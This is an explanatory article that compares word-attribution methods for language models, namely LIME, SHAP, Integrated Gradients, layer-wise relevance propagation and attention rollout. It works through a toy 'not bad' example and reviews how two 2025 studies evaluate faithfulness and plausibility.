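# Evaluating explanation methods for language models: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and attention compared

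## What it means to evaluate an explanation of a model's prediction

A sentiment classifier is a model that labels a text, for example as "positive" or "negative", usually with a probability. For the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic, fascinating, and delightful", a competent classifier outputs "positive" without a reason. An explanation method adds a score for each word, such as 0.45 for "fantastic", 0.20 for "delightful", 0.18 for "fascinating", 0.03 for "movie" and almost nothing for "the". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) uses this sentence as an illustration; the scores are hypothetical. A high score means that, according to the method, the word pushed the model strongly towards its answer. Many methods also give negative scores to words that pushed the other way. Researchers call these word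 scores "saliency scores" or "attributions".

LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and attention visualisation (AMV) are five well-known methods for explaining a model's prediction. Their explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the method is applied to an already trained model without changing it, and local, meaning that they concern one prediction rather than the model's behaviour in general. The methods calculate their scores differently and can contradict one another on the same text and model, as *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a single tweet. If one method ranks "fantastic" as the most important word and another ranks "movie" first, a user needs some way of deciding which to believe, and evaluation metrics are attempts to provide it.

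### Tokens, encoders and decoders

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Methods that use the model's internal workings therefore score tokens, and a researcher who wants one score for "fascinating" may have to combine the scores of its fragments.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly recompute the numbers representing each token as a weighted mixture of the numbers for the tokens it can draw on. The weights are called attention weights. In an encoder model such as Google's BERT, every token can draw on the words before and after it. Researchers turn BERT into a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning it, which means adding a small layer with one output per class and continuing the training on labelled reviews. A decoder-only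 model such as GPT or Llama predicts the next token from only the preceding ones, and generates text by repeating this step.

"Large language model" usually refers to a system with very many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) connects the name with transformers that typically have billions of parameters. For explanations that score words, the difference in output between a text generator and a classifier matters as much as the difference in size. A sentiment classifier makes one choice among two or three labels, and the scores explain that choice. A text generator chooses among thousands of possible tokens at every step, and each step could have its own explanation.

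### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a training set holds hundreds of reviews by one critic, Dana Whitlock, who likes nearly everything. A classifier trained on it can learn that her name predicts praise. It labels the review "Dana Whitlock writes: a fantastic film" positive because of the name. Removing "fantastic" doesn't change the label, but replacing her name with another changes it to negative. A correct explanation therefore gives its top score to "Whitlock", even though that looks like a bug and readers would be satisfied with the wrong explanation, which gives its top score to "fantastic".

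An explanation of a model's prediction can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a classifier with a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. The generator's output will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the classifier reached its label. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations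 an ethical issue, because an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was correct.

Plausibility can still be useful. Atanasova and colleagues assume that people will find explanations easier to follow when the scores resemble human reasoning, but they add that this resemblance does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions.

Looking at the scores will not settle which kind of explanation one has. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of metrics for explainable AI (XAI), make the point with heat maps over a picture of a bird. Their four cases carry over to the Whitlock review:

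| Word with the top score | Classifier relied on "fantastic" | Classifier relied on the name |
|---|---|---|
| "fantastic" | Sound model, faithful explanation | Flawed model, unfaithful explanation |
| "Whitlock" | Sound model, unfaithful explanation | Flawed model, faithful explanation |

A user can see which row applies and wants to know which column does. According to the reviewers, a user who judges an explanation by how it looks reaches the right conclusion only in the top left cell. In the top right cell, the user trusts a flawed model. In the bottom row, the surprising score could come from the classifier or the explanation method, and the user can't tell which.

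The phrase "true reasoning process" is imprecise, which makes faithfulness hard to measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most treatments define faithfulness informally or through separate tests, and gives a more precise definition. It defines faithfulness relative to three things: a model, a family of interventions (such as deleting words) and a tolerance ξ. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ. In the Whitlock case, a high score on "fantastic" predicts that deleting the word will sharply lower the probability of "positive", but the deletion changes little, so the condition fails. The second condition, validity, is demanding because it requires the model's training to have covered the altered inputs. A classifier trained only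 on complete reviews may behave oddly on a review with missing words, and that behaviour is then poor evidence of how it treats the intact text.

Faithfulness under this definition depends on the choice of intervention, so two researchers who alter texts differently can reach different conclusions about the same scores without either making a mistake.

### Why there is no answer key

Explanations in the Whitlock example are easy to check because its author decided in advance what the classifier would rely on. A real classifier has millions of parameters, and researchers cannot read off from them which words decided a prediction. This is why they need explanation methods, and why they use proxies to evaluate how faithful the explanations are. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and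 may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

The most common substitute for an answer key is a set of human rationales, the words that annotators mark as justifying a label. The explanation method is then scored against them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset of such rationales as possible ground truth, though it places the dataset under the evaluation of plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues see no reason to assume that people and models rely on the same words, and they warn that a truthful explanation will score poorly if the model's reasons are strange. For example, a method that correctly picks out "Whitlock" fails by this standard.

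Altering the text can also mislead. If a sentence calls a movie fantastic, fascinating and delightful, removing "fantastic" might not change the output at all, because the other two adjectives mean much the same thing. An unchanged output wouldn't show that the classifier had ignored the word.

Researchers have no answer key for checking explanations, so they have proposed many metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues went through 1,459 papers, screened 866 of them in full and kept 362 that each proposed an original metric or a variant of one. They covered only automatic metrics, which excludes experiments that ask people whether an explanation helped them. They found more than 400 metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with some known or annotated truth. The next largest, with 75, uses the explanation's scores to decide how to alter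 the input. The median group has five references, and eight groups have one.

Eighteen of the 41 groups aim to measure faithfulness directly, which the reviewers call fidelity, and three more do so in part. Twelve concern plausibility. The rest cover properties such as an explanation's length, how quickly it can be computed and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly. Few metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, and researchers have not agreed on when to use each one. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics against each other, so their review does not show which ones agree in practice. They advise practitioners to use several metrics, prioritize fidelity when in doubt, and compare any result with that of random scores as a minimum baseline.

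### Two papers of 2025 and their predecessor

Most of the figures for comparing the five methods come from two closely related papers. The first is the January 2025 paper by Mersha and colleagues that contains the "fantastic" sentence. The second, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, March 2025), uses the same four metrics: human-reasoning agreement, robustness, consistency and contrastivity.

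The January paper covers LIME, SHAP, LRP, AMV, InputXGradient and Grad-CAM. The March paper keeps the first four but replaces InputXGradient and Grad-CAM with another gradient-based method, Integrated Gradients. For the four shared methods, the metric results in the two papers are identical to the last digit, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Both use two collections of text. One has 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, each labelled positive or negative. The other, Tweet Sentiment Extraction, has 31,016 tweets, and its labels include "neutral". The researchers used a random 80 percent of each collection for training and the rest for testing. For the comparison with human reasoning, they drew 100 texts at random from each collection and had three machine-learning experts rank the words that mattered most. Three experts and 200 texts are a small sample of human opinion, and perhaps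 an unusual one.

The five models are TinyBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large, XLM-R large and DeBERTa-xlarge. All are encoder models that the researchers fine-tuned to sort texts into two or three classes, and none works as a chatbot. The March paper calls them LLMs throughout, but the January paper's term, "encoder-based language models", is better. The January paper leaves models such as Llama to future work. A finding about LIME on a fine-tuned BERT may or may not hold for a model that generates text.

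The size of the largest model also needs correcting. Both papers give a range from 14.5 million parameters for TinyBERT to 1.5 billion for "DeBERTa-large", but their model lists and tables have DeBERTa-xlarge. The XLarge model has 750 million parameters, according to its model card on Hugging Face's *DeBERTa* page. The developers' table on GitHub lists 700 million for the backbone, which excludes the roughly 50 million parameters for the vocabulary (50,000 entries of 1,024 numbers each). DeBERTa Large is smaller, with a backbone of 350 million. The 1.5 billion figure belongs to V2 XXLarge, as Microsoft's *DeBERTa* card for that model shows. Unless the researchers ran V2 XXLarge under another name, their largest model is half the stated size and about fifty times as large as the smallest, rather than the hundred times their figures imply. Their statements about what happens "as model complexity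 increases" rest on that narrower range.

Several ideas behind the four metrics come from the 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues, including the use of average precision to measure agreement with people and the comparison of models trained from different random seeds. They tested three architectures: a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short windows of neighbouring words; an LSTM, which processes a text in sequence while retaining information from earlier words; and the transformer BERT. For each architecture, they trained five models from different seeds and kept five more untrained, with random weights.

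Their three datasets all came with human rationales. In e-SNLI, which has 549,367 training examples, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The tweets come from the same source that Mersha and colleagues used, but number 27,478 because only part of that collection has annotated words. The film reviews come from a collection that Zaidan and colleagues published in 2007, with 1,399 texts for training and 199 each for development and testing. The results tables label it "IMDB", so it is easy to confuse with the 50,000 reviews in the 2025 papers. "IMDB" scores from 2020 and 2025 are based on different texts, with rationales from different annotators.

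The texts also differ in the share of words that annotators marked, which affects any comparison with people. The average film review in the 2020 test set has 835 tokens, of which annotators marked about 56, or 7 percent. The average tweet has 20.5 tokens, and they marked about 10, or about half, so a word picked at random is far more likely to be a marked one in a tweet.

| | Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | Mersha and colleagues, January 2025 | Mersha and colleagues, March 2025 |
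|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Six, in nine variants, including LIME and a sampled form of Shapley values | LIME, SHAP, InputXGradient, Grad-CAM, LRP, AMV | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP, AMV |
| Models | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Five encoder models | The same five |
| Random scores as a baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Direct test of faithfulness | Yes | No | No |

The last row of the table matters most. Atanasova and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words step by step and measured how far the model's performance fell. Models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily have high agreement with people, or vice versa, so they concluded that the two are separate properties. None of the four 2025 metrics includes such a test. Mersha and colleagues discuss removing high-scoring words in their January paper, but object that such metrics scale poorly and have mostly been applied to simpler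 models such as random forests. This objection is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues, who had already run their masking test on BERT.

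## How the five methods compute word scores

A two-word review is enough to show how the five methods differ in their calculations. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It gives 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for an empty text. One formula reproduces these four invented numbers. Let a be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b do the same for "bad":

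f(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.8ab

Each word by itself lowers the probability, "not" by 0.1 and "bad" by 0.4. Together they raise it, because the last term adds 0.8 when both are present. An explanation with one number per word can't show this joint effect separately, so the 0.8 has to be included in the scores of the two words. The methods differ in how much of it they assign to each.

### LIME

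*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method uses only a classifier's outputs so that it can work with any classifier.

1. Make N copies of the text with words removed at random. For each copy, first draw how many words to keep and then which ones.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
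3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original: π = exp(−D²/σ²). For text, D is usually the cosine distance, and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula, g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, to the recorded probabilities. Each z is 1 if the copy contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. The best fit is the one with the smallest total of π(f − g)² over all copies.

The coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on are the word scores. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words at K. A preliminary regression (Lasso, which pushes most coefficients to zero) picks the K words, and the final fit uses only those. If K is 10, all but ten words of a long film review score exactly zero. Their version treats a text as a bag of words, so a word that occurs three times gets a single score.

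"Not bad" has only four possible copies. If the full text has weight 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best fit is g = −0.03 + 0.54a + 0.24b, so "not" scores 0.54 and "bad" scores 0.24. This fit predicts 0.75 for the full text instead of 0.8, and −0.03 for the empty text, which isn't a valid probability. The error on the empty text can be this large because that text has little weight.

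The weights can be chosen freely, and they change the scores. If all four copies count equally, the scores become 0.30 and 0. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the scores approach 0.70 and 0.40. On real texts, σ controls the weights. If no word repeats, a copy that keeps half the words is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the original, whatever the text's length. That copy has a weight of 0.25 when σ is 0.25 and 0.71 when σ is 0.5.

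LIME calls the model once per copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a single prediction from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 copies per text for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They explained 500 texts from each test set, which took half a million model calls per dataset for every model they trained.

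LIME chooses the copies at random, so a second run can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise because distant copies carry little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the randomness as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. The toy example avoids the problem because the fit uses every possible copy, but a 20-word tweet has more than a million possible copies.

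The original paper also describes a real case similar to the Whitlock review. A classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Even without the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

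A user can also check how well the fitted formula predicts the classifier's outputs on the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when the classifier is strongly non-linear. A poor fit may mean that no linear formula is faithful. Later researchers have adapted LIME to encoder models. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a version for a BERT model fine-tuned to detect fake news.

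### SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The players are the words and the payout is the model's output.

Start with an empty text and add the words one at a time, noting how far each arrival moves the output. If "not" arrives first, it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and "bad" then moves it from 0.4 to 0.8. If "bad" arrives first, it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, and "not" then moves it from 0.1 to 0.8. The Shapley value of a word is its average contribution over all orders:

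- "not": (−0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.30
- "bad": (0.4 − 0.4) / 2 = 0

The total, 0.30, is exactly the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. The zero for "bad" can mislead, because the word changes the output by 0.4 in either order and the two changes happen to cancel.

For M words the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

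Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations of the form "a constant plus one score per word", only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Local accuracy means that the scores and the constant add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent word scores zero. Consistency, which is unrelated to the metric of that name in the 2025 papers, means that if a model changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other words are, the word's score can't fall. LIME with its usual weights violates local accuracy, consistency or both. The toy fit violates local accuracy because it predicts 0.75 instead of 0.8.

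The theorem does not specify what it means for a word to be absent, and most classifiers have no natural way to process a text with missing words. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of words as the expected output given those words, averaged over what the rest of the text might have been. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) starts with the same definition. Nobody can compute this average for ordinary text, so practitioners delete the absent words or replace them with a mask or padding token. The 0.5 for the empty text depends on that choice, and so do all the word scores.

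The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words. A 20-word tweet has 1,048,576 subsets, and each further word doubles the number. Two approximations avoid this:

- **Sampling orders.** Draw some random orders and average over those. Each order takes about as many model calls as there are words, so 100 orders for a 20-word tweet cost about 2,000 calls.
- **Kernel SHAP.** Fit a linear formula as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy with k of the M words gets the weight (M − 1) / (C(M, k) × k × (M − k)), where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With these weights the regression yields Shapley values exactly if it includes all copies, and estimates them from a sample. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model calls than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

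Kernel SHAP and LIME weight the copies differently. In a five-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.2 to each copy with one or four words and 0.067 to each copy with two or three. Nearly empty copies therefore get as much weight as nearly complete ones, while LIME gives them little. The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, which forces the fitted formula to match the model's output for both. In the "not bad" case, the formula must give 0.5 for the empty text and 0.8 for the full text, and the scores are again 0.30 and 0.

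"SHAP" can also refer to faster variants that use the model's internals. Neely and colleagues ran two of these, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. Mersha and colleagues list SHAP as a perturbation method, which alters the input and observes the output. In the March paper they don't give the variant or the number of samples, so readers can't tell how close their SHAP scores are to true Shapley values.

### Integrated Gradients

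A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, with one backward pass through the network, so getting word scores from them takes little computation. The January paper includes two gradient methods, Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM. Input×Gradient multiplies each input number by its gradient at the actual text. Grad-CAM weights the values in one of the network's internal layers by the averaged gradients of a class's score, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

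The gradient can be zero even when an input matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so Input×Gradient gives x a score of zero, even though increasing x from 0 caused the entire change in output.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline x′ to the actual input x:

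IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the text. For "not bad", a and b take fractional values and rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8α, which rises from −0.1 to 0.7 and averages 0.30. The gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which rises from −0.4 to 0.4 and averages 0. Input×Gradient uses only the gradients at α = 1 and gives 0.7 and 0.4. These scores add up to 1.1, although the output rose by only 0.3.

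Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same scores here, as they do for any formula of this type, regardless of the number of words. At the point α on the path, the formula behaves as if each other word were present with probability α. The probability that exactly the words in S are present is α^|S| × (1 − α)^(M − |S| − 1), and integrating this over α gives the Shapley weight.

A real network's output can curve in any way between the baseline and the text, so the network isn't a formula of this type. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the two methods can then differ, using min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each number. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

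In a language model, the inputs that have gradients are the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Each number gets its own score, so a token can have several hundred scores, which practitioners usually add up to get one.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. In practice the integral is approximated by a sum over a limited number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the approximation. With 20 steps, the approximation formula gives 0.32 and 0.02 for "not bad", a total of 0.34 instead of 0.30. With 100 steps the total is 0.308. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually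 bring the total within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

The main choice in Integrated Gradients is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They concede that it isn't a valid input, since no token has this embedding. Neely and colleagues used the padding token. The baseline affects both the sum of the scores and how that sum is divided among the words. For a text with a positive probability of 0.8, the scores add up to 0.3 if the baseline's probability is 0.5, and to 0.5 if it is 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the baseline's output is near zero, but a two-class classifier can't satisfy this for both classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

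The researchers who introduced Integrated Gradients chose it for its formal properties because every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors of the model, errors of the explanation method and side effects of altering the data. They laid down axioms instead. Sensitivity, for example, requires a non-zero score for an input that alone accounts for a change in output. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores. Among methods that average along a single path, only Integrated Gradients meets all their axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews several such uniqueness results, points out that each one fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs show that Integrated Gradients is a natural choice within its family, but not that its scores are the right explanation.

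### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the output value as the total "relevance" and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. The method began as a way to find the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted LRP to score parts of a transformer's attention layers.

The variant that Mersha and colleagues used, LRP-ε, takes its name from the ε-rule. A neuron j adds up contributions zᵢⱼ from the neurons below it, each of which is a neuron's value times the weight of the connection. If the sum is zⱼ, then neuron i below receives

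Rᵢ = Σ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

with the sum running over all neurons j that i feeds into. The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. Without ε, the relevance it passes down is also 3 and −1. The total is still 2, and this is called conservation: each layer holds as much relevance as the one above.

The ε term is meant to prevent extreme scores. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.5 and its contributions are 3 and −2.9, which nearly cancel. Without ε, the rule passes down 15 and −14.5. An ε of 0.1 halves these to 7.5 and −7.25, but they then total only 0.25, so half the relevance is lost. A larger ε makes the scores more stable but conserves less relevance. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, can also absorb relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference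 Time* (2026) leaves out the bias term on the grounds that it contains no information about the input.

The ε-rule suits layers that compute weighted sums with fixed weights. Transformers contain two components that don't:

- **Attention.** The output of an attention layer is a product of attention weights and token values, and both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Input×Gradient gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, and so counts the product twice.
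- **Layer normalisation.** This step subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result the same, so the Input×Gradient scores add up to almost zero, and the relevance disappears.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) finds that conservation fails in both attention and layer normalisation, and calls the failure in layer normalisation particularly severe. The paper addresses this by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the explanation. Both components then become ordinary weighted sums, and running Input×Gradient on the modified network gives the LRP scores. This is no slower than plain Input×Gradient. But because the attention weights are frozen, the scores leave out any effect a word has by redirecting attention to another word.

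*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to pass relevance through the attention layers instead. It splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so in the example above the weight and the value would each get 1. Relevance can then flow back to whatever determined the weight. A single backward pass scores the tokens and every neuron inside the model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the calculation as R = x ⊙ ∇̃z, which is Input×Gradient with a modified gradient ∇̃ of the output z. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number.

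Mersha and colleagues don't describe in the March paper how they treated attention and layer normalisation. They cite the 2022 rules in their review of earlier work but name only LRP-ε for their experiments. If they applied the plain ε-rule to BERT, LRP's low scores on some metrics could reflect a flaw that later versions have fixed.

The four outputs for "not bad" aren't enough to compute LRP scores, which also depend on how the network arrives at those outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that compute the same function. One computes max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂) and the other max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂), and both replace a negative result with zero. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. If the constant is assigned no relevance, LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients, from a baseline of zero, gives 1.5 and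 −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider LRP's dependence on the network's internals a defect, since two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. It seems less of a defect when a researcher wants to know how a particular network reaches its result.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention visualisation needs no extra calculation, because the model computes attention weights whenever it processes a text. In each attention layer, every token gets three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. As Atakishiyev and colleagues set out, the layer compares the query of each token with the keys of all tokens. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and replaces each token with the weighted sum of the values:

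Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The result is a square table of weights with one row per token. Each layer has several "heads", which compute their own tables in parallel.

Getting one score per word means reducing dozens of tables to a single row. With BERT, practitioners usually average the heads and take the row of the classification token, a special token at the start of the text that the classifier uses to make its prediction. They can then use a single layer or average all of them. Mersha and colleagues write out an average over layers when they define their consistency metric. The March paper gives no formula for AMV itself and cites the software library spaCy for it.

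Averaging ignores the way information moves between tokens. After the first layer, the numbers at the position of "bad" may already contain a good deal of "not". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to take account of this. Transformers also carry each token's own numbers forward unchanged and add them to the attention output (a residual connection). Rollout represents this by mixing the head-averaged table Ā for each layer with the identity table I, in which every token attends only to itself. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the mixture as half and half:

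Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

Multiplying the tables Â from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout.

A made-up two-layer model that reads "not bad" shows the effect. In the first layer, the classification token gives an attention weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.4 to each word. "Not" attends only to itself, and "bad" gives 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.2 to "not" and 0.6 to "bad". Averaging its rows over the two layers gives "not" 0.3 and "bad" 0.5. Rollout uses the same weights but ranks "not" higher, at 0.34 against 0.30 for "bad", because much of what the classification token takes from the position of "bad" came from "not".

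Rollout still takes little compute. The 2020 paper gives its complexity as on the order of d × n² operations, where d is now the number of layers and n the number of tokens. Attention flow, an alternative in the same paper that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, takes on the order of d² × n⁴. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, that is about 120,000 operations for rollout and 14 billion for attention flow.

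Attention scores leave out much of the model's calculation. A token with a high weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero, and the layers between the attention layers transform the numbers in ways that the weights don't reflect. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as describing only how information moves through the attention layers, not the exact changes in the model's internal numbers. Researchers disagree about whether attention counts as an explanation.

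A more basic limitation for classifiers is that neither averaged attention nor rollout gives scores specific to a class. The classifier computes its attention weights before it outputs a label, and the word scores are the same whether the question is why it answered "positive" or why it didn't answer "negative". The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the answer.

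### Applying the methods to generated text

A decoder-only model such as Llama has no dedicated output for the class "positive", but the same calculations apply once a researcher chooses a number to explain. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested methods on Llama and Mistral models and explained the logit of the next token, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. If the prompt asks for the sentiment of a review and the model is about to write "Negative", the researcher explains that word's logit instead of a class probability. Longer answers need a separate set of scores for each generated token.

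SHAP treats the words of the prompt as players, and LIME treats them as removable words. *Towards Transparent AI* describes SHAP as widely used with language models despite its difficulties. The researcher has to decide which parts of the prompt to alter. This choice matters more than it does with a classifier, because removing a word from the review changes the evidence, while removing "sentiment" from the instruction can change the task. Huang and Chan also warn that altered text can become incoherent.

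If only the prompt varies, SHAP and LIME need one model call for each altered prompt, regardless of the answer's length, because a single decoder pass over the prompt and a fixed answer gives the probability of every token in that answer. Gradient methods need separate backward passes for each generated token. Explaining a 200-token answer takes 20,000 backward passes with Integrated Gradients at 100 steps and 200 with LRP.

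This difference helps explain the recent interest in LRP for large models. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and vision transformers, and their software library, LXT, includes an example for Llama. The 2026 work on multimodal hallucinations uses the AttnLRP rules to score tokens while a model is generating its answer. LRP needs a rule for every kind of operation in a network, which is a practical obstacle because new architectures keep adding operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which goes backwards through the record of operations that training software already keeps for computing gradients. It passes relevance on from an operation once all the relevance due to that operation has arrived.

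Attention rollout works less well for decoders. They have no classification token, so one has to read the last token's row instead. A decoder's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so each multiplication can move weight only towards the start of the text, and over dozens of layers early tokens gain weight just because of their position.

### How the methods divide the joint effect

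In the formula for "not bad", "not" has a separate effect of −0.1, "bad" has a separate effect of −0.4, and their joint effect is 0.8. The scores differ only in how much of the joint effect each word receives.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Total | Joint effect credited to each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
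| Input×Gradient | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The scores of 0.70 and 0.40 measure the effect of deleting a single word: deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, and deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4. They add up to 1.1, which is 0.8 more than the overall rise of 0.3, so they are unsuitable for dividing that rise between the words. SHAP divides the rise exactly, but its score of zero for "bad" is a poor guide to the effect of deleting the word. LIME's scores lie between these two sets, at a point that depends on the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address interactions between inputs, of which "not bad" is a simple example.

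The word "not" ranks first in all four rows. The explanations would be the same under a metric that compares only rankings, but different under one that compares the sizes of scores.

Word scores also depend on which class is being explained. With two classes, the probability of "negative" is 1 minus the probability of "positive", so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each word the same score for both classes but with opposite signs. LIME does too if it uses the same copies for both classes. This symmetry no longer holds with three classes, or when a method explains logits, as LRP usually does.

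| Method | What the scores add up to | Negative scores? | Depends on the class? | Access needed | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No fixed total | Yes | Yes | Outputs | One call per copy, often 1,000 to 5,000 |
| SHAP (Kernel or sampling) | Output for the text minus output with no words | Yes | Yes | Outputs | 2ᴹ calls for M words if exact, fewer with sampling |
| Integrated Gradients | Output for the text minus output for the baseline | Yes | Yes | Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
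| LRP-ε and AttnLRP | Roughly the output itself, less what ε and the biases absorb | Yes | Yes | All weights and internal values | One forward and one backward pass |
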